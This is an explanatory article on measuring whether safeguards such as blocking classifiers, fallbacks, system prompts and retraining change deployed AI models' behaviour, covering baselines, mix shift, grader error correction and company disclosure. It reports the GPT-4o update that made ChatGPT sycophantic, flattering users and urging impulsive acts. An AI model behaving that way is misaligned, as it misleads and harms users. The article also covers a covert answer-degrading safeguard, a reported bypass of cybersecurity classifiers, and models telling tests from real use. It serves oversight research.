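# Monitoring whether safeguards change an AI model's behaviour in production

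## What is compared when a company checks whether a safeguard changed its model?

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep adding safety measures, or safeguards, after release, such as filters that block dangerous requests or further rounds of training. Monitoring a safeguard in production means using organic traffic, the conversations that real users start for their own purposes, to find out whether the safeguard changed the model's behaviour, including in unintended ways. The practice is new. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on three workshops and 87 papers for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The gaps it lists include how to set a performance baseline and how far behaviour may stray from that baseline before someone should act.

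Suppose that on a Monday a company switches on a classifier, a small AI model that scans conversations for requests about biological weapons and blocks the ones it catches. By Friday refusals are higher than they were the week before, and the team has to work out why. The classifier may be blocking the requests it should, or it may also be blocking homework questions. University exams may have begun, bringing in more biology questions, a few of which the model refused even before the classifier was added. People who read about the classifier may be testing it. Another team may have edited the model's instructions on Wednesday. Or the rise may be ordinary week-to-week variation.

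All of these produce the same rising line on a chart. To tell them apart, the team needs to know the baseline, which is what the refusal rate would have been this week, with these users, if the classifier had stayed off. Nobody can observe this baseline, so the team has to estimate it, and doing so is most of the difficulty in this kind of monitoring.

### What a safeguard can alter

A blocking classifier does not change the model itself. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. A detector that needs very little compute checks every exchange using the model's internal activations and passes about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier. The system combines the two scores to decide whether to block. A conversation that it lets through should be the same as it would have been without the classifier,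 so the direct effects are all in the conversations that it blocks. These are easy to find because, according to Anthropic's developer page *Refusals and fallback*, a blocked request returns a normal response whose stop reason is "refusal", usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio".

With a fallback, the company sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, does this in Anthropic's own apps, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) names Claude Opus 4.8 as the fallback model. The user still gets an answer, so the refusal count can stay flat while the quality of answers drops. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that a conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and that the trigger can be a file or a search result that the user never typed. When developers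 use Anthropic's automatic fallback, later turns of the same conversation can go straight to the weaker model for about an hour. Anthropic notes that these turns carry no fallback marker, because no model declined them. Counting markers will therefore undercount the fallbacks, so an analyst has to check which model served each turn.

A system prompt, the standing instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation, affects everyone who uses the product, so there is no subset of flagged conversations to inspect. Anthropic used one as a safeguard for Fable 5 after tests showed some worse replies to users who talked about suicide and self-harm. It reported that changes to the prompt on claude.ai largely fixed this, and that fixes in training would follow in later models. Even a single line in a system prompt can have effects its writers don't expect. In April 2026, Anthropic added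 a line to the prompt for Claude Code, its programming tool, that capped the length of replies. The line was meant to make the model less wordy, not to act as a safeguard, and weeks of internal testing had found no problems with it. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* recounts that Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations after users complained, that one of them showed a 3% drop, and that the company removed the line four days after shipping it.

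Further training changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine every reply, so it can alter any behaviour for any user. The company can switch the change off for a single conversation only by running the old model.

A safeguard can also quietly degrade the model, so that it keeps answering but gives worse answers without telling the user. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a safeguard of this kind against people using it to build competing frontier models. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the original description of the methods: rewriting the prompt, steering vectors (adjustments to the model's internal activations) or a light form of retraining. Anthropic estimated that they would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations, and expected little change in behaviour beyond the intended one. Researchers objected, and within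 days Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 instead.

A safeguard that quietly changes the model's replies is the hardest kind to monitor from outside the company, and it is not easy to monitor from inside. There are no refusals to count, and an average over all traffic would hardly change even if the affected organisations noticed a large difference. The only way to see the effect is to compare the quality of replies to the same kind of request with and without the safeguard.

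Every safeguard is intended to stop harmful requests from getting useful answers, and every safeguard also has side effects on other users. The intended effect is written down before launch, so the team knows where to look for it, but nobody has a list of the side effects. Some are foreseeable. Anthropic warns that benign security, life-science and machine-learning work can all trigger its classifiers, and it said at Fable's launch that it had put robustness and coverage first, to release sooner, and would improve precision later. Other side effects are not foreseeable, such as an instruction to be brief making a model worse at coding. Few published cases isolate what a safeguard did to conversations it wasn't meant to affect, so Anthropic's expectation of "minimal behavioral impact" in those conversations should count as a forecast.

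### Users move one factor, the system moves the other

Sort the week's conversations into kinds of request: biology homework, code, recipes and so on. Write w for the share of traffic that belongs to a kind, and p for the rate at which the behaviour of interest, here refusal, occurs within it. The overall rate r is then

r = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ

This is true by definition, and the whole subject rests on it. Users decide the shares. The system decides the rates within each kind, and that is where a safeguard should show up. Now mark the values after Monday with a prime. Adding and subtracting the term w′p for each kind splits the change in the overall rate into two sums:

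r′ − r = Σ (w′ − w) p + Σ w′ (p′ − p)

The left-hand sum is mix shift, a change in what people ask, and the right-hand sum is functional change, a difference in what the system does when given the same kind of request. Mix shift alone can raise the overall rate, even if every p stays the same.

Demographers have long used splits like this to compare death rates between populations of different ages. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) applies a version to machine learning, for cases where a fixed model makes more errors on new data than on old. It uses a shared mix of inputs, restricted to those that occur in both datasets, to split the change in error rate into three steps. The first goes from the old mix to the shared mix at the old error rates, the second from the old rates to the new rates on the shared mix, and the third from the shared mix to the new mix at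 the new rates. Only the second step measures a change for the same inputs. In the paper, the world changes while the model stays fixed, whereas a safeguard changes the system, but the same calculation applies. The restriction to shared inputs applies too, because if a kind of request appears only in the new traffic, reweighting past traffic can't show how the system handled it before.

The identity can mislead in two ways. First, a category may be too broad. If "biology" includes both homework and questions about toxins, a shift from homework towards toxins will look like a change in the system. Second, safeguards also change what users do. Someone who is refused may rephrase the request, retry it several times, or leave for a competitor, and each of these alters the categories' shares of requests. A team that corrects for every change in these shares will remove that part of the safeguard's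 effect from its estimate.

A clear functional change shows that the system behaves differently, but not what caused the difference. If a company adds a classifier on Monday and edits the prompt on Wednesday, either or both could be responsible.

A company can estimate the baseline in four ways. It can use past traffic if it can assume that, without the safeguard, this week would have resembled earlier ones after adjusting for trend and season. Replay generates new replies to old user messages with a different model or configuration, so the requests stay the same. The company can also withhold the safeguard from a random group of current users, since events such as exams and news affect them and everyone else at the same time. Running fixed test prompts before and after the change also keeps the requests the same, but it covers only the cases the team thought to include.

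### Chance, and the terms for it

Rates vary from week to week even when nothing has changed, because each week brings a different sample of conversations. Statisticians start by assuming that there is no change, which is called the null hypothesis. They then calculate the p-value, which is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if that assumption is true. If the p-value is below the significance level, a cut-off the team picks in advance (commonly 5%), the team rejects the null hypothesis. At a 5% level, about one in twenty checks will report a change when there is none to detect.

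Power is the probability that a test will detect a change of a given size if that change exists. It rises with the amount of traffic and the size of the change. A result of "no significant difference" is weak reassurance because the test may have had too little power to detect a change.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a study from OpenAI, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues used replay to forecast how often a new model, GPT-5.4, would misbehave in 20 different ways. They tested whether their forecasts beat ones based on deliberately difficult prompts, and got a p-value of 0.0469, just under the usual cut-off of 0.05. They also tested whether replay beat simply assuming that every rate would stay the same as under the previous model, and got a p-value of 0.6567. The second result does not support the claim that replay was better overall than assuming no change,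 but it does not prove that the two methods are equally good.

A confidence interval is often more useful than a verdict on whether the model changed, because it gives the range of changes that fit the data. A 95% interval comes from a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated samples. For example, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that Anthropic's first system of this type raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, a net increase of 19 refusals. Treated as a simple count, 19 in 5,000 is compatible with a true figure between about 0.2% and 0.6%.

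The usual null hypothesis, that the safeguard changed nothing, is not very interesting for a blocking classifier, because it is false once the classifier has blocked anything. The team wants to know whether the change outside the classifier's target is big enough to matter, so someone has to define "big enough" beforehand.

### A false positive is not a false alarm

Here, a false positive occurs when the safeguard's classifier fires on a harmless request and a person doing ordinary work gets a refusal. A false alarm is an alert from the monitor that behaviour has changed when it has not. Statistics textbooks also call a mistaken alert a "false positive", which can be confusing.

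The two errors can occur independently. If a classifier has wrongly blocked one chemistry question in fifty since the spring, its error rate hasn't changed, so a monitor that looks for changes should not raise an alert. An alert can also go off when the classifier makes no mistakes, because refusals happen to run high that week. In *RAIMON01-BP02 Set operational performance baselines and apply methods for drift detection*, AWS tells its cloud customers only that crossing a threshold "may indicate" drift or degradation, which is about as much as an alert can establish.

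Another measure is the flag rate, the share of traffic that a safeguard flags. Cunningham and colleagues ran their classifier for a month in shadow deployment, where it processed live traffic and the company recorded its decisions without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of queries. That figure can include both harmful queries and harmless ones flagged by mistake, so false positives made up at most 0.05% of queries, but their exact share can't be worked out from the flag rate alone. The 0.05% is also not quite comparable with the earlier 0.38%, which was a rise in refusals on a sample of conversations, although Cunningham and colleagues set the two side by side.

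### What real conversations add, and what they cost

A company could avoid much of this trouble by running the same thousand test prompts every morning, but it would miss problems the prompts don't cover. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out that test suites cover only the failures that someone anticipated and lean towards situations that have already caused problems, and that models can often tell a test from real use. Anthropic learned about gaps in its own tests when three infrastructure bugs degraded Claude's replies in August and September 2025. Its evaluations did not pick up the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers well from an isolated mistake, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

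The users' complaints also did not settle the matter quickly, because at first they looked like the normal run of complaints. Measured rates are also noisy. Williams and colleagues found that, for the typical category of misbehaviour, rates varied more within the life of one model than between that model and its successor, though the largest swings came with new models. They add that OpenAI was updating system prompts and making other adjustments in the meantime, so some of what looks like noise may be the kind of change a monitor is meant to detect. Rare behaviours are even harder to measure. OpenAI does not expect its replay method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages.

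Privacy also limits which conversations a company can examine. During the 2025 bugs, Anthropic's privacy controls restricted which conversations its engineers could open, so they couldn't see the examples they needed to reproduce the faults. Williams and colleagues used ChatGPT conversations only from people who allow OpenAI to use their data for improving models. They left out temporary chats, business accounts, traffic from developers' own applications, OpenAI's coding tool and any conversation with a file attached. If a safeguard mainly hindered professional programmers, a sample like that could show little sign of it for months.

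## What have companies reported after adding safeguards?

Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures from real traffic for three safeguards: a classifier that blocks requests, a round of further training, and a set of fallbacks to a weaker model. In each case the company counted refusals or fallbacks, or graded replies in the conversations the safeguard targeted. None of the figures shows whether replies got better or worse in other conversations.

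### Anthropic's blocking classifiers

In January 2025, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reported a 0.38% increase in refusals when classifiers were added to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The figure excludes refusals the model would have made without the classifiers, although Cunningham and colleagues later call it a refusal rate.

The chart in the paper shows 95% error bars for each system's refusal rate but no test of whether the increase was statistically significant. If Anthropic had used two separate samples of 5,000 conversations, a gap of this size would be significant at the usual 5% level only if the unguarded model refused fewer than about 0.8% of them, since a higher starting rate brings more random variation. But both systems faced the same conversations, and a classifier can only add refusals. If the model's own replies stayed fixed, 19 conversations changed from answered to refused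 and none changed the other way, which would almost never happen by chance. If the model wrote new replies for each system, some refusals would have come and gone at random, and the evidence is weaker.

The 0.38% figure also comes from a classifier that only blocked information about chemical weapons. The same paper reports production figures for two systems that covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well. An early prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, and a version built with better methods had a false-positive rate of about 1.74%.

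The successor that Cunningham and colleagues describe covers all four kinds of weapon. It flagged 0.05% of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. They present this as a large improvement on 0.38%, and their abstract credits the new techniques with dramatically lower refusal rates. Their own traffic measurements suggest the techniques matter less, because when Anthropic built a fresh version of the previous generation, with separate classifiers for requests and replies, it refused 0.073% of production queries. A single classifier that reads the request and the reply together refused 0.038%, and a two-stage version of it refused 0.036%.

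When rebuilt, the old design already had a rate one-fifth of the original 0.38%, and two of the intermediate systems refused less often than the final system flagged. Most of the apparent drop from 0.38% to 0.05% must therefore come from something other than the design changes. Possible causes include differences in thresholds, training data or users, and the switch from counting conversations to counting queries.

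Anthropic had set the thresholds of the three earlier systems using WildChat, a public collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, aiming for a flag rate of 0.1%. In the two-stage system, this target applied only to the second stage. The rebuilt old system and the single classifier had the same target, but one refused nearly twice as many queries as the other in production. Tuning a classifier on public chats therefore gives only a rough idea of how often it will flag requests from a company's own users. The production rates also aren't a controlled comparison, because Anthropic measured each system in its first week live, so the requests differed as well as the classifiers.

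An average over all traffic is also a poor guide to how a safeguard affects particular users, such as chemistry teachers. The 2025 paper notes that the rise in wrongly refused requests was more noticeable for chemistry questions. Cunningham and colleagues found something similar when they tuned several detectors to the same overall flag rate on public chats. The detector that reads the model's internal activations flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so safeguards with the same overall rate can affect different users.

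### OpenAI's update for users in distress

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October 2025 to respond better to people in mental or emotional distress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which OpenAI published on 27 October, gives the results. OpenAI had written detailed guides to good and bad replies in three areas, with help from clinicians, and it counted a reply as undesired if it did not fully comply with them. The table gives OpenAI's estimates of how common conversations in these areas are, how far undesired replies fell in production, and how the old and new versions of GPT-5 scored in OpenAI's tests outside production.

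| Area | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | Fall in undesired replies in production | Compliant replies in offline tests, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 65% | 27%, 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 0.15% | 0.05% | 65% | 77%, 91% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 0.15% | 0.03% | about 80% | 50%, 97% |

The comparison is with the version of GPT-5 released on 15 August. The post omits the rates before and after, the number of conversations graded, their dates and any interval around the estimates. A 65% fall could be from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would spare users many more bad replies. It is also unclear whether OpenAI compared replies from two periods or had both models answer the same messages. If it compared two periods, the result would include the effect of any mix shift.

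The conversations are hard to find because they are so rare. OpenAI compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000. If signs of psychosis or mania occur in 0.01% of messages, a detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand will collect about ten harmless messages for every real one. These false positives need not distort the 65% figure. If both models reply acceptably to the harmless messages, the false positives dilute the old and new rates equally, and the ratio between them stays the same. The ratio would be wrong if OpenAI had changed the detector between the two measurements. OpenAI warns in the post that its measuring tools evolve and that future measurements may not be comparable with past ones.

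The labels are also somewhat uncertain, because clinicians judging whether replies were desirable agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time.

The offline tests showed larger improvements than the production figures in two of the three areas. On the psychosis and mania test, undesired replies fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%, compared with a 65% fall in production. For emotional reliance they fell by 94%, compared with about 80% in production. For suicide and self-harm they fell by 61%, slightly less than in production. OpenAI says in the addendum that it built the new tests around cases its existing models did not yet handle well. A test made from a model's failures makes that model look worse than it usually is, so a new model would probably score higher even if it were no better on average. The production figures are better evidence of what happened to users, despite the missing detail.

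Besides retraining the model, OpenAI expanded access to crisis hotlines, sent sensitive conversations that had started with other models to safer ones, and added reminders to take breaks during long sessions, so these figures don't measure the effect of the retraining alone. OpenAI attributes the 65% figure for suicide and self-harm to the improved model and additional safeguards together.

OpenAI also gives no figures for any change in conversations outside the three areas, including mistakes that the retraining could foreseeably cause. For example, a user who mentions a bad week while asking for help with a cover letter might get a helpline number and less help with the letter.

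### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation, which means using a model's outputs to train a competing one. Anthropic reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. In its launch post, it attributed the matching figure, that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback, to "early data", which must largely predate general use because the post came out on launch day.

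Many of these fallbacks were deliberate. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that it sets its classifiers to catch some requests it knows are probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones get through. Anthropic made this safety margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. In biology and chemistry, most requests of any kind fell back to the weaker model. The 5% therefore includes dangerous requests, ambiguous ones, harmless ones that Anthropic chose to block and harmless ones that the classifiers misread, and Anthropic does not break the figure down.

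The launch post also says that in sessions without a fallback, Fable 5 performs effectively the same as Mythos 5, the version that Anthropic gives to vetted partners with some safeguards removed. This was reasonable to expect, because the two share the same weights. But it was not true of every such session at launch, because the hidden safeguard against frontier AI development weakened replies without triggering a fallback. The affected sessions would have counted among the 95% without a fallback.

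### The hidden safeguard and its reversal

According to the original system card, quoted on Willison's blog (2026), the hidden safeguard was aimed at work on pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, and AI chip design. Anthropic estimated that it would affect 0.03% of traffic and expected most of the effect to fall on 0.1% of organisations. If those organisations each sent an average amount of traffic, the safeguard would have affected roughly 30% of their requests, or more. Companies that train large models may well send more traffic than average, which would lower the share, but the affected requests could still have been a large part of some companies' work.

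Anthropic added the safeguard because it worried that Fable 5 could help other developers build equally risky systems faster, without equally good protections, though it was unsure how serious this risk was. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. An invisible safeguard can have a narrower target, which allowed Anthropic to ship quickly "with very few false positives". The blogger thezvi adds that users learn something about what the classifier catches whenever they see a downgrade. This makes evasion easier, so the company has to block more requests to compensate.

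Critics answered that people need to know when a tool's capabilities are being limited. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) includes some of their reactions. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on openly released models, called it "appalling" to lose access to the best models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, thought the policy supported the charge that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

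Thezvi understood Anthropic's reasoning but thought the decision was a bad mistake because Anthropic counted only the requests that the safeguard altered. Thezvi argued that if users worry about 3% of their requests, the worry does more harm than openly downgrading 0.3% of them. This seems right, and it also affects monitoring. Once people know that a model may be holding back, any odd answer about machine learning can look like sabotage, so complaints become a poor guide to how often the safeguard fires.

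Anthropic reversed the decision about a day after the launch. It apologised and warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The system card's changelog dates the revision to 11 June. The new passage drops the 0.03% estimate and states only that the classifiers should not affect the vast majority of AI development or research. If Thezvi's argument is right, a visible safeguard has to fire more often than a hidden one, but the revised card gives no figure to check this against.

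### Fable 5's return, and the August retraining

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but gave no rate.

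Comparing traffic before and after would have made it hard to get a good rate. Fable 5 had been public for only three days before the suspension, and the first users of a new model include many who are just trying it out. At launch, subscribers were due to have Fable 5 at no extra cost until 22 June, but in July most could spend up to half of their weekly usage limit on it for a week and then had to pay with credits. This change may have affected who used it and what for. Running the old and new classifiers on the same July requests would have avoided these problems.

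Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026) describes how the company rewrote the rules for what its biology classifier should catch, spelled out harmless uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on new data. In the company's testing, biology-related fallbacks, where a request goes to a weaker model, fell by about 85% across its products. People asking about lab results or symptoms should now see far fewer fallbacks, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model.

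The 85% fall covers only biology fallbacks. If biology had caused two in every five fallbacks, the total would have dropped by 34%. The figure also counts every biology fallback, whether or not it was a mistake. A classifier that had become worse at spotting dangerous requests would also produce fewer fallbacks, so the fall is an improvement only if the classifier still triggers when it should. Anthropic reports checking this and finding that it "would still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research, but gives no figure.

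The model that handled flagged requests had also changed since June, from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5. A user who asked about toxicology in both months would have been rerouted both times, but to different models. A count of fallbacks would not show this difference.

Anthropic gave a figure for the August improvement but not for the July deterioration. This is unsurprising in product announcements, but a reader who saw only the published percentages would conclude that Fable's safeguards had simply become less intrusive over the summer.

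### Why the percentages can't be lined up

Fable 5's safeguards fired in 5% of sessions, and the classifier tested on Sonnet 4.5 fired on 0.05% of queries. These figures don't show that Fable 5's safeguards fire a hundred times as often, because they use different units. A session counts as flagged if a safeguard fires at least once in it, so long sessions have more chances to be flagged.

Suppose that every session contains k queries and that a safeguard flags a share q of all queries. If the flags bunch together, so that a session has either all of its queries flagged or none, the share of sessions flagged is also q. If the flags are so spread out that no session has more than one, the share is k times q. The session rate s lies somewhere between:

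q ≤ s ≤ kq

If each session has 20 queries, a rate of 0.05% per query could correspond to between 0.05% and 1% of sessions, and a rate of 5% of sessions could correspond to between 0.25% and 5% of queries. Converting between the two requires knowing how long sessions are and how flags cluster within them, and Anthropic's announcements don't include either. In the same OpenAI traffic, the rate for signs of psychosis or mania was seven times higher when measured by weekly users (0.07%) than by messages (0.01%).

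Rates per task would differ too, because a coding agent may send hundreds of requests to finish one job, possibly over several sessions. One fallback halfway through could ruin the job or make no difference, and a count of fallbacks doesn't show which. The safeguards also differ in scope, since the classifier on Sonnet 4.5 targeted help with weapons, while Fable's covered most of biology and chemistry and a good deal of cybersecurity. Even if the rates used the same units, a higher rate for Fable would partly reflect a decision to block more.

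A more basic problem is that a flag rate, in any unit, measures only how often a safeguard fired. Two classifiers can each flag 0.05% of queries even if one catches most dangerous requests and the other misses most of them. Some changes, such as the brevity instruction in Claude Code or new training, raise no flags.

The flag rate can fall for bad reasons. If biologists stop using Fable 5 because their questions keep going to a weaker model, fallbacks decline even though the classifier is as strict as before. On a chart, this looks the same as a successful retraining. To find out what happened in the unflagged conversations, someone has to read the replies.

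### What companies disclose

Almost everything known about these cases comes from the companies' own announcements. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) studied how much companies tell the public when they change a model after release. They scored seven services that host models and nine companies that offer their own models to developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They define a silent update as an unannounced change that materially affects what users get. A new classifier, system prompt or routing rule can count, as can a change to the model's weights.

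Eight of the nine companies keep a public changelog. These logs record launches and prices much better than changes in how an existing model behaves. Only three or four companies (the paper gives both numbers) document such changes for particular versions, and only two mark which are relevant to safety. Seven publish quantitative safety results, but none gives outsiders a way to confirm that the system answering their requests has the same weights, prompt and classifiers as the one the company evaluated.

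A model can change while its name stays the same. Over nineteen months, the Chinese company DeepSeek made ten documented releases under the name "deepseek-chat". None of the seven companies that also run a chatbot discloses which dated version the chatbot is using at a given moment.

One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so a few marks might differ with another scorer. The study covers only what companies make public, so it can show that an unannounced change would be hard to detect, but not how often companies make one.

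Fable 5's hidden safeguard would probably not count as a silent update, because the system card described it on launch day. Users would still have had no way of knowing when they had received a weakened answer. Anthropic did notify users whenever its July coding classifier fired, but it did not publish how often that happened. A company can disclose that a safeguard exists, tell users when it fires, or publish how often it fires without doing the other two.

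Independent testing could fill some of the gaps, but six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking or competing uses in their terms of service, which may discourage such testing. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. They also want companies to log every change to a system prompt, classifier or routing rule within a fixed period. Outsiders could use such a log to decide when to look for changes in behaviour, though it would not show how a change affected users.

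## What should be measured, and how far can automated graders be trusted?

A company can count the events in its logs, compute simple features of the replies, watch how users react, or have the replies graded. Each is harder than the one before and can reveal more. The easier measures are worst at detecting a reply that complies with the request but is worse than it would have been without the safeguard. Suppose a safeguard is added, and when a user asks for code to work out delivery dates, the model's code no longer handles leap years. No classifier fires, the reply is as long as before, and the user says thanks, so the error will be noticed only if someone tests the code.

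### Logs and surface features

Blocks and fallbacks are already in the logs and cost almost nothing to count, but system prompts and further training leave no such entries.

Surface features are properties that a simple program can compute, such as the length of a reply or whether it contains "I can't help with that". Reply length would have shown that the brevity instruction in Claude Code was working, but not that the code had got worse. A list of refusal phrases finds blunt refusals, but it also counts a letter the model drafted to help a user decline an invitation, and it misses a reply that answers half the question and ignores the rest. If a safeguard makes refusals gentler, the phrase count can fall even though the model refuses just as often.

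### What users' reactions miss

Users rate replies, rephrase their requests or give up. These reactions come from the people the safeguard affects, but most problems don't produce a clear one. *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions* (Potts and Sudhof, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations from WildChat and found failures in nearly two-thirds of them. In 79% of the failures the user gave no overt sign of a problem, in 12% the problem was visible, and the rest were mixed. Often the assistant had given a plausible answer to a different question, or a confident wrong answer that the user accepted. Many users just left, and a company can't tell from a departure alone whether the user gave up or got what they came for.

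The 79% figure is high partly because most conversations had only one user message, so the user never had the chance to complain in the chat. In longer conversations, about half of the failures were invisible. Potts and Sudhof also had newer models answer 2,000 of the old prompts and found far fewer failures. Most of these were still invisible, but that means little because no user saw the new replies.

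Some users also complain more than others. Potts and Sudhof found that visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where people can often tell that something is wrong. A safeguard that made the model worse at fiction might draw fewer complaints than one that made it equally worse at coding.

### Ratings and the GPT-4o episode

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. It was not a safeguard, but the same failure of measurement could happen with one.

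OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains why the company released the sycophantic update. In an A/B test, OpenAI compared the behaviour of a small number of users on the new version with that of users on the old one. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use suggested that users liked the new model. Offline tests also looked good. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

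The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, early usage and feedback had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the old model, which took about 24 hours.

User ratings were a flawed measure for OpenAI's A/B test. People often like being agreed with, so the model's higher ratings came partly from agreeing with users too much. OpenAI had also added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the model's training, so it was judging the model partly on a measure it had trained the model to do well on.

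User ratings could make a safeguard look worse than it is. If a company trains its model to stop endorsing delusions, some of the users it is trying to protect will probably rate the new replies lower.

### Grading the replies

There are too many replies for people to read, so companies use a grader, an AI model that gets a conversation and a written definition of a behaviour and decides whether the behaviour occurred. It might look for deception, or for partial refusals, where the model leaves out some of what the user asked for. A grader could have checked GPT-4o's replies for sycophancy if someone had set it up to do so.

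Worse work is harder to grade because the grader has to know what a good answer would have been. The company can run tests on code, and for most other requests it can show the grader two replies and ask which is better. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with human preferences in 68% of 39,716 such comparisons, where chance would give 50%. Human preferences are noisy, so even a perfect grader would not reach 100%. A grader like this can help detect a change across thousands of replies, but its judgment of any single reply is weak evidence.

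### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

A grader's sensitivity is the share of replies with the behaviour that it flags. Its specificity is the share of replies without the behaviour that it correctly leaves unflagged. The observed rate is the share of all replies that it flags, including both correct flags and mistaken ones:

observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

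Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

observed rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

and solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI graders. People label a sample of replies that the grader has also labelled, called the calibration set, and the company estimates the grader's sensitivity and specificity by comparing the labels. In simulations with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, the usual 95% interval around the observed rate almost never contained the true rate. An interval around the corrected rate that allowed for the limited size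 of the calibration set contained the true rate about 95% of the time.

For a comparison, write the second equation once for the traffic before the safeguard and once for the traffic after it, then subtract. If the grader's error rates stay the same, the last term cancels:

observed change = true change × (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

With the simulated grader, a true rise of 10 points would look like a rise of 6. As long as the grader does better than chance, constant error rates shrink the measured change but can't reverse it.

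### When the behaviour is rare

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives realistic error rates for a recent grader. GPT-5.4 classified pairs of items from different reviews of scientific papers as similar or dissimilar. It was correct on 61 of 70 similar pairs (87.1% sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (96.8% specificity).

Suppose a grader with these error rates checks for deception, which occurs in one reply in 1,000, and a safeguard doubles that rate. Before the safeguard, 100 of every 100,000 replies are deceptive. The grader flags 87 of them, along with about 3,190 honest replies. Afterwards, it flags 174 deceptive replies and about the same number of honest ones. The share of replies flagged rises from 3.28% to 3.36%, so the doubling would be almost invisible on a chart.

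The correction recovers the true rate of 0.1% only if the specificity is known very precisely. If the grader had made two mistakes on the 94 dissimilar pairs instead of three, the corrected rate would be 1.35%, and with four mistakes it would be −1.2%, which is impossible. People would have to label nearly half a million honest replies to estimate the specificity to within 0.05 percentage points.

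Having people check only the flagged replies is much cheaper. They would find 87 real cases in the first 100,000 replies and 174 in the second 100,000. This works only if the grader's sensitivity has stayed the same, so the company still has to check some unflagged replies for cases the grader missed.

### When the safeguard changes the style

A safeguard can also change the style of replies, which can change the grader's error rates. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) had a model rewrite 50 harmful replies and 50 safe ones in different styles. New human labels matched the old ones in 99% to 100% of cases, so the rewriting hardly affected whether the replies were harmful. But when the replies read like stories, a grader built for HarmBench, a set of harmful test requests, missed 36% of the harmful ones, up from 12%. It also flagged fewer of the safe ones.

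Suppose a company uses this grader, and a new system prompt makes the model's replies read more like stories. One reply in ten is harmful both before and after the change.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True share of harmful replies | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful replies flagged | 88% | 64% |
| Safe replies flagged | 22% | 14% |
| Observed rate | 28.6% | 19.0% |
| Corrected with the "before" error rates | 10% | −4.5% |
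| Corrected with each period's own error rates | 10% | 10% |

The observed rate falls by a third although nothing has improved. Correcting it with the old error rates is even more misleading, because the result is below zero, and an analyst might round it up to zero and report that the safeguard had eliminated harmful replies.

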